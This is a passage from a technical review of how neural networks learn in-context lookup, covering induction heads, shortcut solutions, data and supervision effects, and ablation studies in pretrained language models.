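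By the three-part test, this is strong evidence of a learning failure. The architecture and task stayed the same, but training failed from the default initialization and succeeded from the new one. That success shows that suitable weights exist for the lengths tested.

However, Trockman and colleagues tried only three learning rates, and Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba often learns recall only within a narrow range of rates. With a finer search, some of the runs with default initialization might have succeeded. Initialization would then explain less of the improvement, but the failures would still come from training rather than from Mamba's capacity.

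The new weights also supply part of the solution, much like starting the toy loss with one of its two strengths already in place. The researchers designed them after studying a hybrid model in which one true attention layer had learned to copy, but ordinary training on large amounts of text can produce similar structure. One layer of a pretrained 48-layer Mamba had almost no decay and similar C and B matrices. Starting every layer of a 12-layer model with that layer's weights made copying much easier to learn. Fine-tuning a pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba on 50-token strings gave results similar to training from scratch with the new initial weights.

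### How much a few seeds can show

Most of these comparisons use between three and ten seeds, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to estimate how often training fails. Even if all n runs succeed, the true failure rate could be substantial. The highest rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Seeds, all successful | Failure rate not ruled out |
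|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |

How researchers combine runs also affects what can be concluded from them. The median accuracy over ten runs can be 100% even if four fail, although Zhong and Andreas report that their wide networks succeeded consistently. Zhang and colleagues chose the best of nine learning rates for each seed, which shows what an initialization scale can achieve but not how reliably it works at any one rate.

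If changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the training examples, the effects of the two are mixed together. It is therefore unclear whether the starting weights or the order of the examples explains why some of Saparov and colleagues' runs succeeded and others failed. Researchers can separate the two effects by training from the same starting weights on several data orders, and from several sets of starting weights on the same data order.

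The map of competing circuits gives indirect evidence of how much random differences between training batches matter. If each of its several thousand seeds also drew its own batches, as is usual, these differences had little effect at the sharp boundaries, which they would otherwise have blurred. They may have mattered more at the blurred boundary between the two circuits that share α, although runs in which both circuits formed would produce the same blur.

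## Experiments that vary training data and supervision

Even with good starting weights, a network may not learn lookup if it can get the right answers on its training data some other way. Researchers can study this by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the data or the training signal.

### Copying by match or by position

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, designed a task that a network can solve either way. Each training sequence has ℓ filler tokens, a trigger, an output token, another ℓ filler tokens, and the same trigger again. The network must then predict the output token. With ℓ = 3, trigger T and output B, the input is

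x x x T B x x x T

where each x is a random filler token. An induction head would find the earlier T and copy the token after it. But the two stretches of filler always have equal length, so the answer is also in a predictable place. If the second trigger is at position p, the answer is at position (p + 1)/2, which is 5 here. A network can copy from that position without matching any tokens.

Moving the first trigger distinguishes the two solutions. In the sequence `x T B x x x x x T`, the answer is at position 3, but the shortcut still copies from position 5.

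The theory covers a one-layer network whose input at each position includes the previous token, so it doesn't have to learn a previous-token head. All its weights start at zero. One gradient step trains the value matrix, and a second trains the matching matrix.

The second step strengthens two kinds of match. One links the second trigger's position to the answer's position, and the other links a trigger to whatever follows an earlier copy of it. Each sequence contributes to both with a strength of about 1/ℓ, because untrained attention is spread evenly over the input. Sequences with different values of ℓ build different positional matches, but they all strengthen the same trigger match. If a fraction q_ℓ of the training sequences has filler length ℓ, the strongest positional match has this share of the total:

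R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

Kawata and colleagues call R the max-sum ratio. These are its values when all the listed lengths are equally common.

| Filler lengths in training | R |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 3 to 15 | 0.18 |
| 15 to 20 | 0.19 |

Greater variety and longer sequences both lower R. With n possible triggers, each trigger's match gets 1/n of the total, so training finds the induction solution when R is small compared with 1/n. The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both proportional to 1/n. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly wherever the first trigger is, and if R is above the upper one, it fails on some sequences.

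So variety in distances helps the induction head, but variety in triggers hurts it, because every token has its own coordinate in this network and the network must learn to match each trigger individually. The resulting head would not match a trigger that never appeared in training, so it is less general than the induction circuit described earlier.

Suppose there are 10 triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. If the filler lengths are equally common and start at 1, training needs 12,367 different lengths to bring R down to the threshold. If they start at 10, it needs only 17. Kawata and colleagues showed that using lengths 1 to 10, with frequencies proportional to length, reaches the threshold with the least compute. The average squared length, their measure of compute, is then 55, compared with 348 for the 17 equally common lengths.

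Their experiments agreed with the theory. Networks trained on a wider range of lengths did better when the first trigger moved, and networks with more triggers needed a wider range. Many errors were copies from the position that the shortcut predicts. A three-layer transformer showed the same trend with a more gradual transition, although it had to learn the previous-token step and all its weights were trained with a standard optimizer. The theorem also covers sequence lengths that never occur in training, up to the network's maximum, but these experiments tested only new trigger positions within lengths seen in training.

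By the three-part test, this is a failure to learn lookup. Training on varied data shows that suitable weights exist, but training on uniform data doesn't find them, and only the data differ. However, the shortcut also gives perfect training accuracy, so the uniform data contain no examples that it gets wrong.

### Looking up or recognizing a known source

A network can also memorize what its training data have in common instead of learning lookup. Reddy (2023) studied how data affect which solution a network learns in an in-context classification task, and Edelman and colleagues (2024) tracked how induction heads form on Markov chains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains when each solution forms and what limits it.

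In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of K random Markov chains with ten states each. A two-layer transformer of width 64 had to predict the next state. It could use four strategies that Park and colleagues had described in 2024.

| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate probabilities from the context | Count states | Count what followed the current state |
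| Recognize a known chain and recall its probabilities | Identify the chain from its state counts | Identify the chain from its transitions |

To count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state, a transformer needs an induction head that averages over all its matches. This head also works on new chains, while recognizing which chain produced the sequence works only for the K chains used in training.

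But recognition has an advantage on those K chains. After 100 states, the context contains only about ten transitions from each state, which give a rough estimate of that state's ten transition probabilities. The same 100 states may be plenty to identify which of 50 chains produced them, and the network can then use the probabilities stored in its weights. Recognition therefore reaches a lower training loss than lookup if the network can store all the chains.

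Which strategy the network learned depended on two thresholds.

| Number of chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It recognized chains and never formed an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It formed an induction head, then gradually switched to recognition |
| Above about 7,000 | It is expected to keep the induction head |

The lower threshold exists because the induction head and memorization compete during training. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, K, but memorization takes longer as K grows. Whichever solution predicts better early on receives more of the gradient, which slows the other. At K = 94, some runs formed the induction head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 iterations, though they differed only in their random seed.

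Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned lookup and memorization. To slow lookup, they scaled down the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous state, without changing what the network computed, and the threshold roughly doubled. With 120 chains, for example, the same architecture and data should lead to lookup at the normal learning speed and to memorization at the reduced speed. Giving the second feed-forward network the identity of the chain made memorization faster and raised the threshold about tenfold.

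The upper threshold is less certain because no experiment can run long enough to show that a network keeps its induction head permanently. The estimate of 7,000 chains, which have 630,000 independent probabilities in total, comes from extrapolating how long the head lasts before memorization overtakes it. A separate extrapolation, based on the fraction of chains that the network memorizes, gives about 5,000. In a simplified model, the threshold depended mainly on the size of the vector that identifies the chain and the depth of the network that decodes it, which supports the idea that limited storage sets the threshold.

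Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade. One possible explanation is that, between the thresholds, the network can still represent the induction head, but another solution fits the training data better. The fading would then not be a failure of optimization, even though the network gets worse at predicting new chains.

### Two circuits that share a first step

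The memorizing circuit also begins with attention to the previous state. The first feed-forward network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The last feed-forward network combines the average with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

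The memorizing circuit also performs a kind of lookup, but it builds its key from the whole context and retrieves from the weights. A previous-token head could therefore belong to either circuit, so finding one is not enough evidence of an induction circuit.

Good predictions on new chains are not enough to establish that a model uses an induction head either. Given enough training chains and an average vector of about 100 dimensions or more, the memorizing circuit can predict new chains by storing the observed transition frequencies in that vector.

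### Small regularities that help the circuit form

The data also affect how quickly an induction head forms. In the toy loss with two strengths a and b, neither has a gradient when both are zero. Gibson and colleagues found that training on Markov chains reduces this problem because partly useful correlations give each part of the circuit a small gradient of its own.

One such correlation is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier. With ten states, the average probability of return is about 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. Attending to the previous state therefore slightly improves predictions even before any other head uses the information. A second correlation makes the later head more likely to learn to match states.

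Replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw removed the first correlation but left the task's longer-range structure in place. The strength of previous-state attention then grew as the square of training time rather than in proportion to it, so it started much more slowly.

In Gibson and colleagues' simplified theory, the time to form an induction head grows roughly as N/log N for sequences of length N when the network predicts only the last state. Muşat and colleagues' theorem gave N² for recall of random pairs, starting from zero weights. These results are compatible because each pair appears only once in the recall task, which offers no comparable shortcut for the gradient. Tests with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and relative position encodings fitted the N/log N formula, but Gibson and colleagues caution that it doesn't capture more sophisticated optimizers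 and position encodings.

### Binding a symbol to a register

Kawata and colleagues' shortcut uses position, but a network can also take a shortcut based on token identity. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a working-memory task from cognitive neuroscience. The network must compare each new symbol with the last symbol stored in the named register. An instruction then determines whether the new symbol replaces the old one.

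| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Register 0 / register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | K | different | K / empty |
| Store | 1 | M | different | K / M |
| Ignore | 0 | M | different | K / M |
| Ignore | 1 | M | same | K / M |

The last two rows have the same instruction and symbol but different answers, so a network has to use the register. The networks had two attention layers with two heads each and no feed-forward layers. After training, their keys encoded the instruction and the register, and their queries encoded the register to read. Keys for ignored symbols received 0.4% of the second layer's attention on average. Patching a key changed whether the network could retrieve that key's symbol, and patching a query changed which register the network read.

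In a control task, each register had its own set of symbols. For example, if register 0 only ever holds letters from A to M, the letter itself shows which register it belongs to. Networks trained on this task did not learn to select by register. When ignored symbols also had their own set, the networks didn't learn to use the store and ignore instructions either.

The control shows that these networks didn't use registers as keys, but they may still have performed some other kind of lookup. For example, a head could find the last stored symbol from the same half of the alphabet, and the patching test for registers would not detect it.

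The difference mattered when the tests paired symbols with registers in new combinations. Networks trained on the full task, with 5% of symbols withheld from each register, got 99.7% of the new pairings right. Withholding 60% lowered this only to 95.3%. The two kinds of control network scored 77.2% and 88.6%. The second kind scored only 80.8% on familiar pairings in the same test, so the new combinations can't fully explain its lower score.

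Even training on the full task didn't always produce clean register lookup. Soni and colleagues trained 20 networks from different starting weights. All were at least 94% accurate, but only five were perfect, and some of the others scored as low as 49% on the patching tests. A network could therefore reach 94% accuracy without learning the intended mechanism.

Learning the two-register task first also helped networks learn a harder version with three registers. Networks trained from scratch on three registers reached 95.4% accuracy, while those trained first on two registers passed 95% within a few epochs. Training first on the control task helped much less. Wang and colleagues' curriculum proofs show a similar benefit from short chains, although here the easier task helped mainly when it required the same kind of lookup.

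### When the induction head is the shortcut

Researchers sometimes want a transformer to learn a solution other than copying from the context. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer attention-only transformer seven items in a hidden order, A > B > … > G. The context listed every pair of neighbours both ways round, with the correct labels. The network then had to predict which item in another pair ranked higher. Each sequence used a new order, so the network couldn't store the order in its weights.

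When every query was also a pair of neighbours, the answer was already in the context. The network formed previous-token heads and induction heads, found the matching pair and copied its label. On pairs such as B and D, which require combining B > C with C > D, it did no better than chance. It did somewhat better on pairs that included A or G, but those items can be identified without any chain of reasoning because they appear with only one neighbour.

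The network could infer the order if non-neighbouring pairs were added to the training queries, or if it was first trained on linear regression from examples in the context. Geerts and colleagues found that the network trained first on regression had diffuse attention and no induction circuit. They suggest that regression encourages the network to give each item a single numerical rank, which makes distant items easy to compare.

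Nothing in the neighbour-only data shows that the relation is transitive. As Geerts and colleagues point out, answering only the pairs in the context is therefore a legitimate solution, and the result is evidence about inductive bias rather than the network's capacity.

They also ablated the second-layer heads one at a time. Removing one head with a low induction score did the most damage, and removing any other had little effect. When they kept only that head and one other in the second layer, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head matched and copied. Selecting heads by the usual attention score for induction heads would therefore have left out a head the circuit needed.

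### Lookup that almost always works

In the previous examples, one solution fits the training data but fails systematically elsewhere. A network can also learn a nearly correct lookup that makes occasional errors. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied this with sequences of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a bit. After a read, the network must return the most recently written bit, so the answer to "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read" is 0.

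A two-layer transformer can represent the task. The first layer can copy each instruction to the bit after it, and a head in the second layer can fetch the latest written bit. Liu and colleagues trained much larger networks, including a standard model with six layers and 19 million parameters, on sequences of 256 instructions. About 80% of the instructions were ignores, and the rest were split equally between writes and reads.

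The transformers appeared perfect on new sequences of this kind but made scattered errors on sequences with far more or far fewer ignore instructions. The number of errors varied widely between seeds, and even between points in one training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs. An LSTM needs to hold only one bit here, which would explain why it does well on this task but not on associative recall.

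The sparse test sequences had 98% ignores, compared with 80% in training. Correct answers to earlier reads repeat the stored bit, so the nearest copy of that bit follows the most recent write or read instruction. For a read late in a training sequence, the probability that this copy is more than 50 instructions back is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. In the sparse test it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Any valid sequence can occur in training, but sequences with such long gaps are very rare there.

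Dense sequences, where only 10% of instructions are ignores, produce errors that rare long distances don't explain. They contain about 115 writes on average, compared with about 26 in training, and the head must pick out the latest. Softmax can spread the attention over several writes. Sharper attention is only a partial remedy, because a sharp head can put most of its weight on the wrong write. Training penalties that favoured sharp attention cut errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them.

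Changing the training data reduced errors the most. When Liu and colleagues trained the standard model on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences, 6 of 25 runs made no detected errors. Larger models, longer training and more data of the original kind helped far less. The successful runs show that the architecture can handle sequences of these lengths, so the original errors came from the solutions that training found.

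A model that makes no test errors may still not have learned an exact rule. If the roughly 300,000 test predictions were independent, a model with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors. The mixture also includes the difficult sequences in training, so success on them is not evidence that the network can extrapolate to even rarer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar errors cause some of the false statements large language models make, but they did not test this.

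### Supervising the intermediate results

Ordinary training finds a nearly correct solution for flip-flops, but it can miss most of the routine for multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained only on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of the products right. The same architecture reached 100% when training began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them, until this network also had to give the answer directly.

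Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, starting from the ones digit, and let r_{k−1} be the carry from the previous column. The value in column k is

ĉₖ = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ + r_{k−1}

The answer digit is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the rest is carried. The ones digit needs one product, while the thousands digit needs four products in its own column and a carry that depends on six more.

In the successful network, first-layer heads attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions. Second-layer heads then retrieved that information by attending to the relevant positions. For the hundreds digit, for example, they attended to positions where the first layer had collected a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The network therefore used the sequence as a scratchpad and retrieved information by location. The evidence for this account is mainly attention maps, but changing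 individual input digits also affected the expected output digits, and ĉₖ was much easier to read from this network's internal vectors than from the failed one's.

The failed network first learned the last two digits of the answer and its leading digit, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, although a flat loss could also be a very long plateau. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer failed in the same way, which they cite as evidence that scale doesn't help. But they also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%, so scale or earlier training may help considerably.

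They then trained the small network to predict ĉₖ as well as the answer digits, using an added linear readout. This extra training signal let it reach perfect accuracy without any written steps, probably because it rewards partial progress. A network that knows three of the four products in a column can estimate their sum more accurately, but may still be almost unable to predict the sum's last digit. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the same lack of partial credit made long chains hard to learn.

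This meets the three-part test well. The two successful training methods show that a network of this size can multiply four-digit numbers. Ordinary training misses the solution, but training with different supervision finds it. However, the extra signal was designed for multiplication, so it isn't a general remedy.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes the idea that multiplication inherently requires information from distant positions. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network had 321 weights and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. By applying its updates repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of 4,096-bit numbers.

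This shows that the distance depends on the layout and on how many steps the network may take. But the grid already contains the individual products, and the training data include the correct result of every update. Bai and colleagues' network had to collect the digits itself and answer without writing intermediate steps, so it still needed retrieval. The layout was not sufficient either, since transformers trained on the same grid predicted single updates perfectly but failed when they had to apply updates repeatedly on larger grids.

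## Induction heads in pretrained language models

Induction heads form early in the training of large language models, even though the models learn from ordinary text that nobody designed to teach lookup. Researchers broadly agree that these heads copy earlier text, but disagree about how much of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, depends on them. The question also matters because induction heads are a standard test of methods for explaining networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses them as a case study in three chapters.

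Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a large role in in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. A larger difference means that the model predicts better after reading more of the text.

### An abrupt change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached 0.4 nats, where it stayed, meaning that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Heads that passed the prefix-matching test appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models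 showed none of these changes.

The changes in individual predictions looked like the copying an induction head would do. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursley" once the name had occurred. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. At this point the models may have learned to combine layers in general, which would have let induction heads and other mechanisms form together. The large models had only about 15 saved checkpoints each, so two separate changes could look simultaneous. The constant 0.4 nats also doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same afterwards, because predictions at the 50th token keep improving, and maintaining the same lead over a better baseline may take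 new mechanisms.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified models, each head could mix the key at position j with the key before it:

kⱼ′ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head mixes a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion s between 0 and 1 that training sets. This mixing replaces a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction, as with the convolution on keys in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments. One-layer models with mixed keys developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Mixing the keys is an intervention, but it helps any mechanism that needs the previous token's key, not just induction heads.

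Ablation tests the heads more directly. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. In small models with feed-forward networks, removing them also reduced in-context learning, but some of it could come from interactions between attention and the feed-forward networks. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models. They graded the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning as follows.

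| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |

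Three further arguments make the claim plausible for large models. Some induction heads also seem to match patterns that are similar but not identical, the known mechanism could plausibly support such inexact matching, and the measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones. But none of these arguments shows how much in-context learning would remain without the heads.

### The function stays while the heads change

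Even if induction heads cause the early improvement, the same heads may not be responsible for it later. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its feed-forward networks. The test sequences consisted of random filler, a pair A B, more filler and another A. A head counted as an induction head if, from the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as a baseline for other positions.

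Induction heads had appeared by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. OLMoE already had them at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion. The previous Pythia checkpoint that Xu tested was at 1.1 billion tokens, so the heads in Pythia could have formed within Olsson and colleagues' window, but the checkpoints are too far apart to confirm it.

Each model ended training with only three or four heads that passed the test. At least half of these passed within the first 2% of training, but so did other heads that later lost the pattern. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final sets of heads by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was about a third for every model, the same as when two sets of four heads share two. OLMo only gained heads, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest ones. OLMoE's top two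 early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

A head that no longer passes an attention test may still contribute to induction, so Xu set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured accuracy on the same kind of sequence. Removing the Pythia heads that would later lose the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the input. Removing the corresponding OLMoE heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at first and still lowered it by 4.0 at the end.

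The difference seems to depend on what each head turned into. One OLMoE head became a sink, and removing it no longer mattered. Another became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still caused a 3.1-point drop. Removing a duplicate-token head that had never passed the induction test caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer.

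Xu describes finding the earlier copy of the current token as a step of the induction circuit. The pointer-arithmetic version needs this step, but the version with a previous-token head doesn't. The duplicate-token heads may instead deliver the current token to the query by a second route, as three heads did in Redwood Research's scrubbing experiment. Patching the duplicate-token heads' outputs could show what information later heads get from them.

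The causal results are also less precise than the attention results. By the end of training, the models got only 4% to 5% of these sequences right. A loss of three or four points is therefore most of their accuracy, but random variation is large relative to numbers this small. Xu used four to eight random controls to allow for this. Each model comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how typical its changes are.

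Xu also found that a head's output can change well before its attention pattern does. For Pythia's strongest induction head, a measure of how many independent directions its output used rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training. Its attention to B was only four times the baseline at 1.1 billion tokens and passed the threshold at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion. This fits the idea that progress begins before it becomes visible, as in the toy loss. But the measure also rises in heads that develop other functions, so it doesn't specifically predict induction.

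### What in the training text produces the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to particular training samples in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a measurement of the trained model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample z, parameters θ belonging to one head and a score f for that head, the influence is

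−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on the sample, both gradients are with respect to θ, and H describes the curvature of the loss. A sample is influential if learning from it moves the head's weights in a direction that strongly affects the score.

Chen and colleagues tested these estimates by retraining the models. Repeating the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made induction heads form earlier. Removing the samples' contribution to the gradient delayed or weakened the heads. Adding or removing the same number of random samples had little effect. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples, so these samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

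The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code, database rows, and a meaningless four-letter string repeated over and over. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly through training instead of arriving just before the heads formed. Influential samples from other periods also worked when Chen and colleagues inserted them into the critical period, from step 1,400 to step 1,500. At Pythia's roughly two million tokens per step, this period falls about 3 billion tokens into training.

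In one run, Chen and colleagues randomly masked the gradients of 95% of the samples in that period, and the induction scores still rose noticeably. Induction heads therefore don't depend on a small set of special examples. They conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the model has seen enough tokens.

However, learning to copy may depend more on the number of weight updates than on the number of tokens. Masking 95% of the samples removes most of the tokens from training but need not reduce the number of updates. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that three models trained with different batch sizes each learned to copy from context after about 38,000 updates, although they had seen different numbers of tokens. In its main experiment, copying accuracy jumped at 15 billion tokens, after the training loss had settled at around 5 billion.

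The number of updates doesn't reliably predict when induction heads form either, since they were already forming in Pythia after about 1,400. The learning rate also matters, according to the same paper, and accurate copying may require more than the first appearance of an induction head. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore specific to particular training set-ups.

Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, describe the relevant property of the text with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred before in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token is also the same as before. Take these ten words:

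the cat sat and the cat ate and the fish

Four of them repeat an earlier word: the second "the", the second "cat", the second "and" and the third "the". The frequency is 0.4. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", and the second "and" again by "the", but the other two repeats have new continuations, so the reliability is 0.5.

Frequency is how often an induction head has a chance to act, and reliability is how often copying would be correct. The "Mrs Potter" error is a case of low reliability. XML is high in both because the same tags recur in the same order, which may explain why Chen and colleagues found such text so influential.

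Chen and colleagues also used a language model to extract repetitive patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by 10% to 16% by the end of the training interval, with no detectable harm to general language modelling. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model worked better in the 160-million-parameter model than patterns found with the larger model, so the useful patterns don't seem specific to one model size.

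In these experiments, in-context learning, again measured by the fall in loss over a text, improved when induction heads formed faster and worsened when they formed more slowly. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link between the two, though they acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders. The results are causal evidence about the training data, but they don't isolate the effect of induction heads, because repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use its context, and removing it would weaken them all.

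### Removing the heads from larger models

In-context learning also has a narrower meaning, few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several solved examples of a task and then a new case for the model to solve. Olsson and colleagues chose the measure based on loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but a mechanism that matters for that measure may not matter for few-shot learning, and vice versa.

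In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on a sequence of 50 random tokens given four times, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages from unrelated text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

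A third intervention kept the heads but stopped each position from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This blocked the induction pattern but left the rest of the heads' attention available.

Some tasks used arbitrary labels, so the model had to rely on the examples. In one, it had to label letter sequences like X H X H "Foo" and random ones "Bar". In another, pairs of a fruit and an animal had one label, and pairs of a piece of furniture and a profession had the other. These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B with ten examples, in percent, where guessing would score 50%. Three percent of the model's heads is about 31 heads.

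| Task | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Their induction pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (X H X H) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

On the letter tasks, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy almost to chance, and blocking only the induction pattern caused most of that drop. On the word task, removing the heads lowered accuracy by 30 points and blocking the pattern lowered it by 17, so these heads also contributed in some other way. Removing only the top 1%, about ten heads, cut accuracy on repeated letters to 59.7% but barely affected the word task. Crosbie and Shutova report that on ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads brought few-shot performance close to what the models achieved with no examples.

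A single induction head is less reliably important. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small models and measured how well they copied from context. The effect was larger than the average effect of removing one of 24 random heads by 9.6 standard deviations in OPT-125M, 4.3 in Pythia-160M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M, but it was weak or not significant in GPT-2 models. Other heads may have compensated in GPT-2, since Mistry and colleagues eliminated its tendency to continue lists in order by ablating its induction heads. In the 2026 experiments, removing the feed-forward network from the same layer as the top head did at least as much damage as removing the head, so even simple copying doesn't depend on attention alone.

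### Heads that carry the task

Few-shot learning may require more than copying. For the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", the answer is "late", which doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites.

Some attention heads carry information about the task in a form that researchers can move between prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) calls this information a function vector. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

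*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

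Removing induction heads would therefore also remove some function-vector heads. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, and used separate tasks for scoring heads and for testing.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

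Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss over a text, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

Crosbie and Shutova also used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain their large effect. They selected heads by prefix matching alone, so the heads they ablated may have included function-vector heads. Their blocking experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of head either. If each example ends with a colon and a label, the query also ends with a colon, so attending from it to the earlier labels counts as the induction pattern. Todd and colleagues found that heads with large function-vector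 effects attend this way, although only some of them also act as induction heads on repeated random tokens. Blocking the pattern would therefore disrupt these heads as well.

The tasks also differ. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the correct label is always in the prompt, so copying a label from a similar example is a good strategy, but copying can't produce the answer to a new antonym question. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks while sparing the function-vector heads would show whether the tasks or the choice of heads explains the difference in results.

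Induction heads could still help models develop few-shot learning during training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads score highly for induction first and later become function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. This is speculative, since the same heads might have become function-vector heads without an induction stage.

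### Copying tokens and copying words

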